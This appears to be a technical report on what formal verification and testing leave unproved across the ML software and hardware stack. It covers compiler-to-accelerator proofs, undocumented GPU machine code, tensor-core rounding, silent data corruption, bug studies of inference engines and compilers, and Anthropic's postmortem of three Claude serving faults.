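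Serving engines split models in similar ways, but a proof about serving would also need to cover the stored results from earlier tokens and the changing mix of requests. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking whether implementations of the same model in different frameworks are equivalent. This matters whenever an operator serves a model with code that differs from the developer's.

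### When one command runs a whole layer

Some AI accelerators have commands that compute an entire layer. The compiler replaces the layer's code with a few writes to the chip's control registers, and a wrong setting in one register can make the result wrong. For a linear layer on FlexASR, an open-source accelerator for speech recognition, the compiled code contains a single loop. The hardware then runs 28 loops, nested up to seven deep, and moves data between its buffers.

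Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, compare the original code with a formal model of the hardware. Their system, Bolt, works in three stages:

1. The user rewrites the original code until its loops line up with the hardware loops that do arithmetic. The linear layer took 29 rewriting steps to match 10 loops.
2. The user states which tensor element each cell of the hardware's buffers should hold during each loop.
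3. Bolt combines the two programs into one that runs them side by side, and Z3 checks that they stay in agreement.

The team tried six operations on FlexASR and a second accelerator, HLSCNN, and proved four at the hardware's real size. Proving three kinds of pooling, which summarises groups of numbers, took between five and seven minutes each. Proving a convolution that adds its output to earlier results took 5.7 hours. The proofs for the linear layer and the ordinary convolution did not finish within the six-hour limit, so the team proved them only for scaled-down hardware. Unlike TrainVerify, Bolt has no theorem that extends a small case to a large one.

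Bolt doesn't model rounding. FlexASR uses its own number format, and Bolt represents multiplication in that format as an unspecified function. A rewrite rule lets the user replace ordinary multiplication with this function as if the two were equal. The proof therefore shows that the chip multiplies the right pairs of numbers, but not how accurate the products are. The proof also assumes that the rewrite rules are correct.

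Still, Bolt connects a compiler's output to a formal model of the chip, which the other three systems don't attempt. It could do so because another project had published such models for a few open accelerators. NVIDIA provides no equivalent model for its machine code.

### The closed last step

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recalls that audiences often responded to GPUVerify, a tool that proves kernels free of data races, by asking "but can you trust the GPU compiler?" Random testing of compilers for OpenCL, another GPU language, later showed that their doubt was justified. Every proof about PTX, including those by Koska and colleagues, depends on ptxas being correct.

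NVIDIA publishes a specification of PTX but none of SASS, according to *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025). *CuAsmRL* (2025) describes the SASS instruction set as "only vaguely documented". Translating PTX to SASS also discards information that a validator would want. According to *CuLifter* (2026), PTX records whether a value is an integer or a floating-point number and keeps branches in a structured form, whereas SASS registers have no types and much of the branch structure is lost. *CuLifter* describes a tool that reconstructs a typed program from SASS.

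Even PTX leaves some results unspecified. If a multiplication and an addition don't specify how to round, ptxas may merge them into a fused multiply-add. A validator would have to accept both versions, or the kernel would have to specify the rounding for every multiplication and addition.

Outsiders have learned much about SASS by experiment. NVIDIA supplies a program that turns machine code into readable instructions, but no public tool that does the reverse for recent data-centre GPUs. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* (2026) presents a system that learned the encoding from examples and rebuilt 3.41 billion bytes of executable code exactly, across three generations of chips. This establishes which bits represent each instruction, but not what the instruction does.

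In *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (October 2026), Stapleton went further and replaced almost all of NVIDIA's software on one machine, a DGX Spark with a GB10 chip. Stapleton directed AI coding agents, which recovered the instruction encoding from an open-source compiler called NAK, the chip itself, and the output of NVIDIA's compiler for small probe programs. To model the chip's arithmetic, the agents tried candidates until one matched the chip's output in every bit. They also wrote a program of about 900 lines that replaces libcuda, NVIDIA's closed driver library.

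The new software served a 35-billion-parameter language model without loading any CUDA library, and its output was identical to that of an exact reference program. It still used NVIDIA's open-source kernel module and firmware. Stapleton could not replace the firmware because the chip rejects any without a valid signature.

This shows how one chip encodes instructions, rounds results and receives work, which is much of what a formal model would have to describe. But the evidence comes from tests of varying strength. Stapleton checked nine mathematical functions on all 2³² possible 32-bit inputs. Nobody can do that for a fused multiply-add, whose three inputs have 2⁹⁶ combinations. The work also bypasses ptxas instead of verifying it, so it gives no assurance to operators who still use NVIDIA's compiler.

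No published tool appears to check ptxas's machine code against the PTX it came from. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes a similar tool, which decides whether two compiled kernels give bit-for-bit identical results. On AMD hardware it reads the chip's own assembly language, but on NVIDIA hardware it reads PTX, so it does not check ptxas's translation to machine code.

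Validating ptxas's output the way seL4's developers validated GCC's would require a formal model of SASS that covers the waiting times and the rules for memory shared between threads. Operators would also have to make sure the GPU runs the validated code, because the driver may recompile the PTX on the server. An attacker who compromises the compiler could change what a model does without changing its source code or weights.

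## What does the hardware leave unproved?

Proofs about kernels and compilers assume that the chip does what its formal model predicts. That assumption combines three claims: the design meets its specification, the specification is public and exact, and each manufactured chip behaves as designed. Since the 1990s, manufacturers have proved that some of their designs meet their specifications. Outsiders have had to work out the specification of GPU matrix units by experiment. A proof about a design cannot show that a particular chip is free of defects.

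### Proofs about floating-point circuits

In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor learned that it sometimes divided incorrectly. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bug affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers, so a test of a billion random pairs would have had an 89% chance of missing it. After an expensive recall, chip makers began to prove their arithmetic correct.

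Harrison verified division and functions such as exponentials for Intel, and Russinoff verified arithmetic units at AMD, as *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) recounts. Other proofs covered the Pentium 4's multiplier in 2002 and the Itanium's combined multiply-add in 2004. These early projects either checked only the algorithm or took months to years of manual work.

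Part of the difficulty is that a circuit calculates very differently from its specification. The divider in XiangShan, an open-source RISC-V processor, finds the quotient a few digits at a time over many clock cycles. SoftFloat, a C library that serves as the reference, divides two whole numbers in a single step. The two share no intermediate results, so nobody can match them step by step.

Cao and colleagues had language models write the proof in Lean, with two extra descriptions between the circuit and the reference:

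1. The circuit matches a calculation with whole numbers. The hardware stores the remainder as two numbers that must be added together, which saves time on carrying digits. The calculation stores it as one number. In each round it finds two base-4 digits, d₁ and d₂, and replaces the quotient q with 16q + 4d₁ + d₂.
2. That calculation, with its rounding, matches the IEEE 754 definition of division, "divide exactly, then round".
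3. SoftFloat matches the same definition.

Together these show that the circuit and SoftFloat give the same bits for every input. As with CakeML and Silver, nobody has to trust the descriptions in between. Before the proof for the multiply-add unit began, a million random tests exposed four mistakes in the models' first version of the IEEE 754 definition.

| Unit | Lines of design | Lines of proof | Time |
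|---|---|---|---|
| XiangShan adder | 762 | 1,826 | 8 h 3 min |
| XiangShan multiplier | 1,318 | 21,782 | 7 h 58 min |
| XiangShan divider | 2,233 | 35,026 | 10 h 46 min |
| XiangShan fused multiply-add | 2,186 | 170,923 | 29 h 39 min |
| NVDLA matrix unit, 8-bit integers | 35,320 | 121,175 | 6 h 48 min |

A commercial equivalence checker verified the adder in 25 seconds but failed to finish any of the other four within 24 hours. Automatic solvers work poorly on multiplication because the number of cases grows too quickly.

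The same system found a bug in PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor. The FENCE instruction should leave every register unchanged, but one unusual encoding of it set a register to zero, so a program that had stored 5 there would read back 0.

These proofs cover designs written in Verilog, but not the later steps that turn Verilog into transistors. They also rely on unproved programs that translate Verilog and C into Lean. NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA published in 2017, is far simpler than a data-centre GPU, and its integer arithmetic involves no rounding. No published proof appears to cover the matrix units in NVIDIA's or AMD's data-centre GPUs. The companies may have such proofs, but outsiders can't check them or see which specification they used.

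### Keeping an accelerator's engines in step

An accelerator can compute every product correctly and still give a wrong answer if one part reads data before another has written it. Amazon's Trainium chips have separate engines for matrix, vector and other operations, each running its own list of instructions. The engines coordinate through shared counters. An engine adds 1 to a counter whenever it finishes an instruction, and another engine can wait until the counter reaches a given value.

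The compiler can work out that value in advance for code without loops, but not for a loop whose length depends on the data. A simple solution is to stop every engine after each iteration and reset the counters, but faster engines then sit idle.

Sung, Shyamsunder and colleagues (2026), in *A Barrier-Free Synchronization Algorithm for Multi-Engine AI Accelerators*, calculate the value while the program runs. Suppose the loop contains N instructions on the engine that produces the data, the needed instruction is number K, and it must have finished r times. The other engine waits until the counter reaches

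N·r − (N − K).

If the loop has two instructions and the first must have finished three times, the engine waits for the value 2 × 3 − (2 − 1) = 5, because two full iterations add 4 and the first instruction of the third adds 1. If each iteration of the waiting engine needs data from two iterations earlier, it waits for this value in its fifth iteration. It doesn't wait in its first two iterations.

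Sung and colleagues proved in about 15,000 lines of Lean that each wait ends exactly when the required data is ready. On a set of machine learning kernels, their method was 10% to 45% faster than stopping all the engines.

The proof starts from a list of dependencies between instructions. If the list omits one, the algorithm adds no wait for it. The proof covers the algorithm but not the compiler code that implements it. It also assumes that the engines behave as the formal model describes, for example that each engine finishes its data instructions in order.

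### What does a matrix instruction compute?

A GPU does most of a language model's arithmetic in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. One instruction multiplies many pairs of numbers and adds up the products. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) explain in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* that tensor cores don't follow IEEE 754 because rounding after every addition would need expensive extra circuitry. No public document specifies what tensor cores do instead.

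Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, worked it out by testing ten generations of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD:

1. To find the order of additions, they made one product a huge number X, another −X, and the rest a tiny number y. Any y added before X and −X cancel is lost. If the answer is 2y, then exactly two of the tiny numbers joined the sum after the cancellation.
2. To find the precision, they computed −1 + 1 + ε, halving ε until the answer was no longer ε.
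3. To find the rounding rule, they constructed sums that fall a quarter, a half or three quarters of the way between two representable numbers.
4. They wrote a program that follows the rules they had found, and compared it with the GPU on over a million random sets of inputs for each instruction. Whenever the two differed, they revised the program and tested it again.

MMA-Sim needs nine different algorithms to match the hardware in every bit, except for some of the codes stored inside "not a number" values.

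On NVIDIA's chips, most of these instructions compute the products exactly and shift them to the scale of the largest term. They then cut off everything beyond F binary places and add up what remains. The order of additions inside one instruction therefore doesn't matter, but small terms can be lost. For 8-bit floating-point inputs on the Hopper generation, F is only 13. If an instruction adds 32 products, each equal to 2⁻¹⁴, to a running total of 1, every product is cut off and the answer is 1. The newer Blackwell generation has F = 25 and gives the correct answer, 1.001953125. Other researchers had already blamed Hopper's low precision for unstable training of language models.

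Cutting off terms in this way can also make the answer fall when an input rises, an effect that *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* identified. On the older V100, F is 23. Take four products of 2⁻²⁴ and add them to a running total c:

- If c = 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the largest term is just below 1, so the scale is finer and the products survive. The answer is 1 + 2⁻²³.
- If c = 1, the scale is coarser and all four products vanish. The answer is 1.

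A proof that assumes larger inputs never give smaller sums would be wrong for this chip, even though the assumption holds for ordinary IEEE 754 addition.

AMD's arithmetic has changed from one generation to the next. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, found that the MI100 adds small groups of 16-bit products exactly and rounds once. Its successor rounds after each addition and replaces very small numbers with zero. The MI300X rounds some terms down, towards minus infinity. Xie and colleagues show the effect with this sum:

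2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001.

The MI300X's 16-bit instruction gives −0.25. At the scale of the largest product, the smallest step it can represent is 0.25, so it rounds the last term down by a whole step. Rounding to the nearest number or towards zero would give 0, which is much closer to the exact result.

Because of these differences, switching to another GPU can break bit-for-bit agreement even if the kernel adds numbers in the same order. Khattak and colleagues conclude that no software setting can remove the differences.

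A proof about rounding could use a model such as MMA-Sim as its definition of the instruction, but the model would become part of the trusted base. An instruction that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, and the researchers tested around ten million. Targeted tests can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for. An earlier study concluded that the MI100 keeps three extra bits when it adds, but Khattak and colleagues found that it keeps every bit. A published specification from the manufacturer would remove the guesswork, but somebody would still have to prove that the chip's design meets it.

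### Chips that silently give wrong answers

The Pentium bug was in the design, so every chip made to that design had it. A manufacturing defect, or wear over months of use, can instead make one circuit in a single chip give wrong results, sometimes only at certain temperatures or loads. If nothing raises an error, this is called silent data corruption.

In 2021, Google and Meta each reported processors in their data centres that calculated incorrectly without warning. Meta later put the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*.

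A training run that uses thousands of GPUs for weeks is likely to include a faulty one. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed 6 interruptions to silent corruption. Google estimated that silent corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of production training. At that rate, 16,000 GPUs would have an incident about every five days. These figures agree fairly well, but they include only the corruption that somebody noticed.

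*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) attributes 37 of the interruptions (5.5%) in a job with about 32,000 GPUs to numerical problems or silent corruption. Engineers often had to investigate these by hand, whereas automatic tools could find and remove servers with some other kinds of fault.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage using 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. The researchers trained the same model on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software made all healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from the fault.

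On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values computed by the attention layers were wrong, while three machines made no errors in that experiment. Errors often came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100. In a single training step, the error in the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights) was at most 5% of the gradient's size. During pretraining, the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted away from those trained on the healthy machine. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing model, the loss on some faulty machines jumped suddenly, and in some cases this ruined the weights.

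An ordinary-looking loss therefore doesn't show that the hardware is sound, and neither does the absence of obviously invalid numbers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, with one connection at a time stuck at 0 or 1. Of about 600 million corrupted values, 51% became zero and 48% became some other ordinary number. Only 1% became infinity or "not a number", the values software usually looks for.

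Much less is known about silent errors during inference. NVIDIA's *Silent errors in large scale LLM training* describes their effect on large-scale training and inference as "poorly understood". The studies compared in *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) inject faults deliberately and measure changes in accuracy or output, so they do not show how often faults occur in a real service. That paper examines flipped bits in stored results that several requests share, so one fault can affect many users. Later training steps sometimes correct an error, but a user may act on a wrong answer immediately.

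### Why a proof about the design cannot help

A theorem about a chip design applies to every chip that implements the design. A chip with a broken connection doesn't implement it, so the theorem remains true but doesn't apply to that chip. seL4's proofs likewise apply only to hardware that behaves as the proofs assume.

Designers can prove that a circuit tolerates certain faults, such as any single connection stuck at 0 or 1. The theorem depends on the assumption that no other kind of fault occurs. Only physical evidence can support that assumption, and a chip that passes every test today may develop a defect next month. Some of the faulty machines that Ma and colleagues studied had been healthy until customers used them for training.

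### Redundancy and screening

The most direct protection is to repeat the computation. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error takes twice the computation, and correcting it by majority vote takes three times. The repeated runs should use different circuits, since a permanently faulty circuit can give the same wrong answer twice.

Training can avoid some of that overhead. Many training systems discard intermediate results to save memory, then recompute them later. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues) uses this repeated work as the second copy and runs the rest of the duplicate work when the GPU would otherwise be idle. On up to 32 GPUs, checking every operation slowed training by only 3% to 14%. A server answering users' requests usually has no such repeated work to reuse.

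Operators can also screen machines before using them. Ma and colleagues describe stress tests at installation and a short training run whose correct results are known in advance. The provider repeats tests when a customer returns a machine. Screening adds no overhead to a running job, but it can't detect a defect that develops partway through a months-long job. A single test can also miss an existing defect. The three machines that made no errors in one experiment by Ma and colleagues had all failed the provider's tests.

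Another option is to monitor the job as it runs. The detector used by Lei and colleagues first looks for signs of corruption with a lightweight test, then runs a more reliable check on suspicious cases. It slowed training by only 0.86%, but it relies on features of training, and the lightweight test is not guaranteed to catch every fault.

### A checksum for a matrix product

Matrix products allow a much cheaper check than doing all the work again. Suppose a GPU has to compute AB = C:

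| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, row 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B, row 1 | 5 | 6 |
| B, row 2 | 7 | 8 |
| C, row 1 | 19 | 22 |
| C, row 2 | 43 | 50 |

The columns of A add to (4, 6). Multiplying this by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. These must equal the column sums of C, and they do, since 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. Similarly, the rows of B add to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these gives 41 and 93, which are the row sums of C.

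If a faulty circuit returns 54 instead of 50, the second column of C adds up to 76 instead of 72, and the second row to 97 instead of 93. The error must be 4, in the entry where that row and column meet, so the software can correct it without repeating the multiplication.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while both sets of checks take about 6n² operations, which is about 0.15% extra arithmetic when n = 4,096. The real slowdown is larger because the GPU also has to read the matrices from memory to add them up, and the checks add proportionally more work for small matrices. When B contains a model's weights, a serving engine can add up B's rows once in advance and reuse the result for every request.

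These checks provably detect and locate any single wrong entry, as long as the checks themselves run correctly. With several errors the guarantee is weaker. If the entries of C were 20, 21, 42 and 51, all four would be wrong but every row and column sum would be right. Such exact cancellation is unlikely by chance. Correcting errors is harder than detecting them because a single fault often corrupts many values. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, faults in control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one GPU core.

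Because of rounding, the two ways of calculating a floating-point checksum usually give slightly different results even on a healthy chip. The software therefore has to allow a tolerance, and an error smaller than the tolerance goes undetected. Tung and colleagues found that faults flip the low-order bits of a number more often than the high-order ones, so many errors will be small. Integer products don't need a tolerance, because their checksums are exact if nothing overflows.

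The checks also don't cover other parts of the model, such as softmax, or data that was wrong before the software computed the checksums.

### Drivers and firmware

The driver and firmware determine which kernel runs, on which data and when, so a fault in either can break the system's guarantees even if the kernels and chip are correct. No published proof appears to cover a complete GPU driver or the firmware of a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA's use of SPARK is evidence about a particular component only if the company publishes which properties it has proved. The signature that NVIDIA's chips require on firmware confirms who issued it, not that the code is correct.

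Operators rely mainly on testing and gradual release. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that went out zone by zone for six days, then stopped automatically because too many machines in one zone had restarted badly. A known hardware fault had frozen those machines before the update reached them. The team adjusted the check and finished the rollout nine days later.

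For those two weeks, machines in the same cluster ran different firmware. A proof about one version would have covered only the machines running it, and the operator would have needed a record of which version each machine was running when it produced an answer.

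## Which layers have hidden the most discrepancies?

Developers and users of AI software have filed thousands of public bug reports, and researchers have sorted samples of them by symptom and cause. Most of the reports describe crashes or failed installations, in which the software returns no output to compare with the intended one. The evidence about discrepancies comes from the other reports, in which the software finished normally but returned a wrong result.

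### Kernel libraries

*An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) examined seven open-source libraries: FlashAttention, FlashInfer and xFormers, which provide attention kernels; bitsandbytes, which provides kernels for quantised models; and CUTLASS, DeepGEMM and Triton. It collected 9,099 reports, kept 3,181 closed ones that described a definite failure, and analysed a sample of 300 with an identifiable cause.

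Of the 300 reports, 53 (17.67%) concerned wrong results. In another 155, the library failed to install, start or compile. Excluding those 155, wrong results make up 37% of the remaining 145 reports.

Across all 300 reports, the most common causes were incompatible software versions (76), faulty compiler transformations (46) and wrong build settings (35). Wrong results had more varied causes, including faulty logic, indexing and memory access. One attention kernel in xFormers stored the number of remaining keys in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. On longer inputs, the number overflowed and the kernel returned "not a number", which could turn an image generator's output black.

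A sampling kernel in FlashInfer passed the same variable to a library routine as both input and output, although the routine requires separate storage for the two. The kernel occasionally returned token IDs outside the vocabulary, even when only one token had a nonzero probability. The fault appeared only with some versions of NVIDIA's software, so the maintainer could not reproduce it at first.

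### Graph compilers

In an early study from 2021, Shen and colleagues examined bugs in three graph compilers, TVM, Glow and nGraph. Nearly 20% of the bugs they found involved types, especially tensor types. According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 151 of 575 bugs in the 2021 study (26.3%) led to incorrect outputs.

Wrong outputs make up a larger share of the most serious reports about PyTorch's torch.compile. PyTorch's developers marked 296 reports as high priority in the year to April 2025, and 138 of them concerned torch.compile, more than any other component. Wrong outputs accounted for 57 of those 138 reports (41.3%), almost as many as crashes.

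Li and colleagues then studied 116 confirmed wrong-output bugs in torch.compile from a two-year period:

| Where the fault arose | Bugs | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operations into simpler ones or into low-level code | 44 | Mishandled special cases and loss of precision |
| Managing memory | 39 | Losing track of which tensors share memory |
| Recording or reusing the graph | 23 | Missing part of what the Python program does |
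| Elsewhere | 10 | |

The memory bugs often involve two names for the same data. Suppose y is a view of part of the tensor x, and the program replaces every number in y with its absolute value. That part of x should change too, but in one bug the compiled program left x unchanged.

Another bug came from reusing an old graph. A model was meant to return the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it ran. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler failed to detect that the model's position in the list was still changing. A test that ran the model once would have passed. Li and colleagues tried five automatic testing tools, which together detected 33.8% of the bugs in their benchmark and none of the graph bugs.

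Proofs of rewrite rules, such as TensorRight's, would not address the memory and graph bugs either, and these make up more than half of the 116. TensorRight's rules treat tensors as mathematical values, which cannot share memory, and assume that the compiler has already recorded the right graph.

*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at that recording step, which a component called TorchDynamo performs. Of 123 bugs, 88 caused crashes, 28 (23%) gave inconsistent results and 7 caused timeouts. A major source of the bugs was incomplete support for flexible features of Python. For instance, a programmer can define when two objects are equal, but in one case the compiled program ignored the definition and used Python's default.

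Studies that generate test programs report anything from 14% to 40% wrong results:

- *NNSmith* (2022) reports 72 bugs, of which 17 gave wrong results.
- *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports 42 confirmed bugs, of which 6 gave inconsistent results.
- *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* reports 25 bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, of which 10 were miscompilations.

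These shares depend partly on the kinds of program that each tool generates.

### Inference engines

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. Crashes accounted for 65%, unexpected output for 13%, and hidden internal errors for 1%. The most common root cause was an incorrectly implemented algorithm (184 cases), followed by incompatibility with particular hardware or its software (138) and misconfiguration (105).

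Wrong output was often easy to recognise. In 102 cases the engine produced unexpected tokens. The output contained garbled characters in 37 of these, was meaningless in 20, was the wrong length in 15 and was repetitive in 13. The other 17 were harder to spot, because the output varied between settings or environments even with all randomness turned off.

Some bugs broke the separation that a serving engine should maintain between requests. In llama.cpp, one sampling method used a variable that all workers shared, so one request could affect the tokens sampled for another.

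*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 313 bug fixes from 2024 rather than bug reports. Incorrect functionality accounted for 36.52% of the fixes in Hugging Face's Transformers library and 43.37% of those in vLLM. The most common cause in both was misuse of a programming interface. One vLLM bug could produce wrong answers when the maximum text length was not a multiple of the block size, for example 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16.

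The libraries' own tests missed most of these bugs. Jiang and colleagues attribute 41.73% of the misses to inadequate test cases, 32.37% to missing code for running the relevant test, and 25.90% to weak checks on the result.

Only one of these studies selects silent errors and then divides them by layer. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, found 90 silent errors in vLLM and a rival engine, SGLang, and analysed the 70 that developers had closed:

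| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Serving engine's own logic | 30.6% |
| Model code or settings | 25.5% |
| Inference kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision alone | 19.4% |

A fault in vLLM caused Gemma 3 to give plausible wrong answers. When asked for the total cost of a food order, the model running in the Transformers library added $15, $3 and $2, included the fee and tip, and correctly answered $29. In vLLM, it calculated the same three amounts but then added 15 + 15 + 15 and answered $100. The fault reduced the model's accuracy on one benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before finding that vLLM was misusing sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to recent tokens.

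Ekka is a tool for diagnosing such faults. It runs the same prompt through the faulty engine and a reference engine, matches their components, and finds the first component where the results diverge too far. To allow for rounding, it calculates

(engine's distance from a 32-bit reference) / (16-bit reference's distance from the same 32-bit reference).

If ordinary rounding moves the reference by 0.01 and the engine is off by 0.012, the ratio of the two is 1.2, which is unremarkable. If the engine is off by 0.5, the ratio is 50 and the component probably has a bug. Ekka's first diagnosis was correct in 80% of benchmark cases, and it also diagnosed four new errors, which the developers confirmed. But Ekka needs a correct reference implementation, and the reference can also be faulty. In one FlashAttention report described by Gao and colleagues, the kernel was right and rounding in the 16-bit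 reference caused the disagreement.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 in the systems that serve Claude, the company's language model. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI.

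| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted tokens | Missing top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Request routing, above the engine | Configuration of the TPU servers | XLA compiler and sampling code |
| Began | August 5 | August 25 | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
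| Fix or rollback | September 4, with rollout continuing after September 16 | September 2 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

**Misrouted requests.** Some short requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window, and the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there. The worst hour was on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

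This routing fault lies outside every layer from the weight file to the chip. Even if every server had run its software perfectly, the request would still have gone to the wrong one. A full-stack proof would therefore have to cover the software that chooses a server.

A performance optimisation sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to an English question might include a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic traced the problem to a misconfiguration and reversed the change.

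**Missing top tokens.** The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, where the engine should always pick that token. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA could convert some operations to 32-bit arithmetic for speed. Different operations then ranked different tokens as most probable.

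To see how a token can disappear this way, suppose one operation finds a maximum probability of 0.501 in 32-bit arithmetic. Another selects tokens with a probability of at least 0.501, but reads the probabilities in bfloat16, which rounds 0.501 to 0.5. No token qualifies, so the most probable token is lost.

Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when it rewrote the sampling code to fix the disagreement. This exposed a second bug. The software chose tokens with an approximate "top-k" operation, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but for some batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. On TPUs, the error could appear or vanish depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic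 switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use.

Proofs would have to rule out the two bugs in different ways. The top-k error was a miscompilation, which a verified compiler should prevent. But the conversion to 32-bit was a documented XLA option, turned on by default. A compiler could satisfy a theorem that allowed this extra precision, as Icing allows marked expressions to be rearranged, and still cause the December problem. The proof of the sampling code would have to show that the code keeps the top token whichever precision the compiler chooses.

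#### Why evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and initial tests of changes on small groups of servers did not reveal how much worse the answers had become. The benchmark scores were noisy, and an isolated error might not change them because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Regular evaluations also did not run continuously on the production systems, so they could miss routing faults.

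User complaints were the main signal, but they were confusing because the faults affected different models on different platforms at different rates. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, making the problem harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It later developed more sensitive evaluations and planned to run them continuously on the real service. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, marks the problem as resolved on September 17.

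### The same weights in different programs

The Claude incident also shows that the same model can behave differently depending on who serves it. Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on Anthropic's own service, but peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The two TPU faults affected only Anthropic's service. Anthropic aims for equivalent quality on every platform, but a customer comparing the three services in late August could have concluded that they ran different models.

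Anyone can run an open-weight model's file through two engines, as Gu and colleagues did with Gemma 3. A provider using the affected vLLM release would have served its customers a faulty version of the model, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed this because the weight file matched the developer's exactly. Liu and colleagues report a similar case in which vLLM's output differed from the original model's because vLLM had implemented rotary position encoding incorrectly.

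Training and inference can also produce different results, since they often use different code. Someone training Llama 2 13B with bitsandbytes found that the model scored worse when evaluated during training than in a separate run afterwards. The user attributed this to the library reusing an index from one batch of data for the next, which could make a matrix product select the wrong numbers. In another case, a FlashAttention kernel produced correct outputs but severely wrong gradients, so a test of inference alone would have missed the error. The kernel skipped certain blocks of the attention calculation when producing an output, as instructed, but calculated the gradients as if it had included them all.

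A compiler bug had similar effects on OLMo, an open language model. Li and colleagues report that a fault in torch.compile kept the model from converging in training.

Such differences matter particularly in reinforcement learning, where an inference engine typically generates the answers and a separate training program calculates each token's probability. Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the training program gives it 0.25. Many training methods use the ratio of the two, 1.25, to measure how much the model has changed since it generated the answer. If both programs use the same weights, the model has not changed, and the method is correcting for a discrepancy between the programs.

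### Discrepancies by layer

The table combines these counts with figures from earlier work on kernels and chips. Most of the studies record how many bugs developers closed but not how long each bug had been giving wrong results.

| Layer | Number and kind | Detection | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file and its conversion | 8 of 929 engine bugs produced wrong model files without warning | Bug reports | Not reported |
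| Numerical format | 19.4% of root causes of silent errors in two engines | Comparison with a reference engine | Not reported |
| Model code | 25.5% of the same root causes | Comparison with a reference engine | Months for the Gemma 3 fault |
| Serving engine | 30.6% of the same root causes; 122 of 929 engine bugs gave unexpected output | Accuracy tests and bug reports | Not reported |
| Request routing | One fault in Claude | User complaints | 30 days until the first fix |
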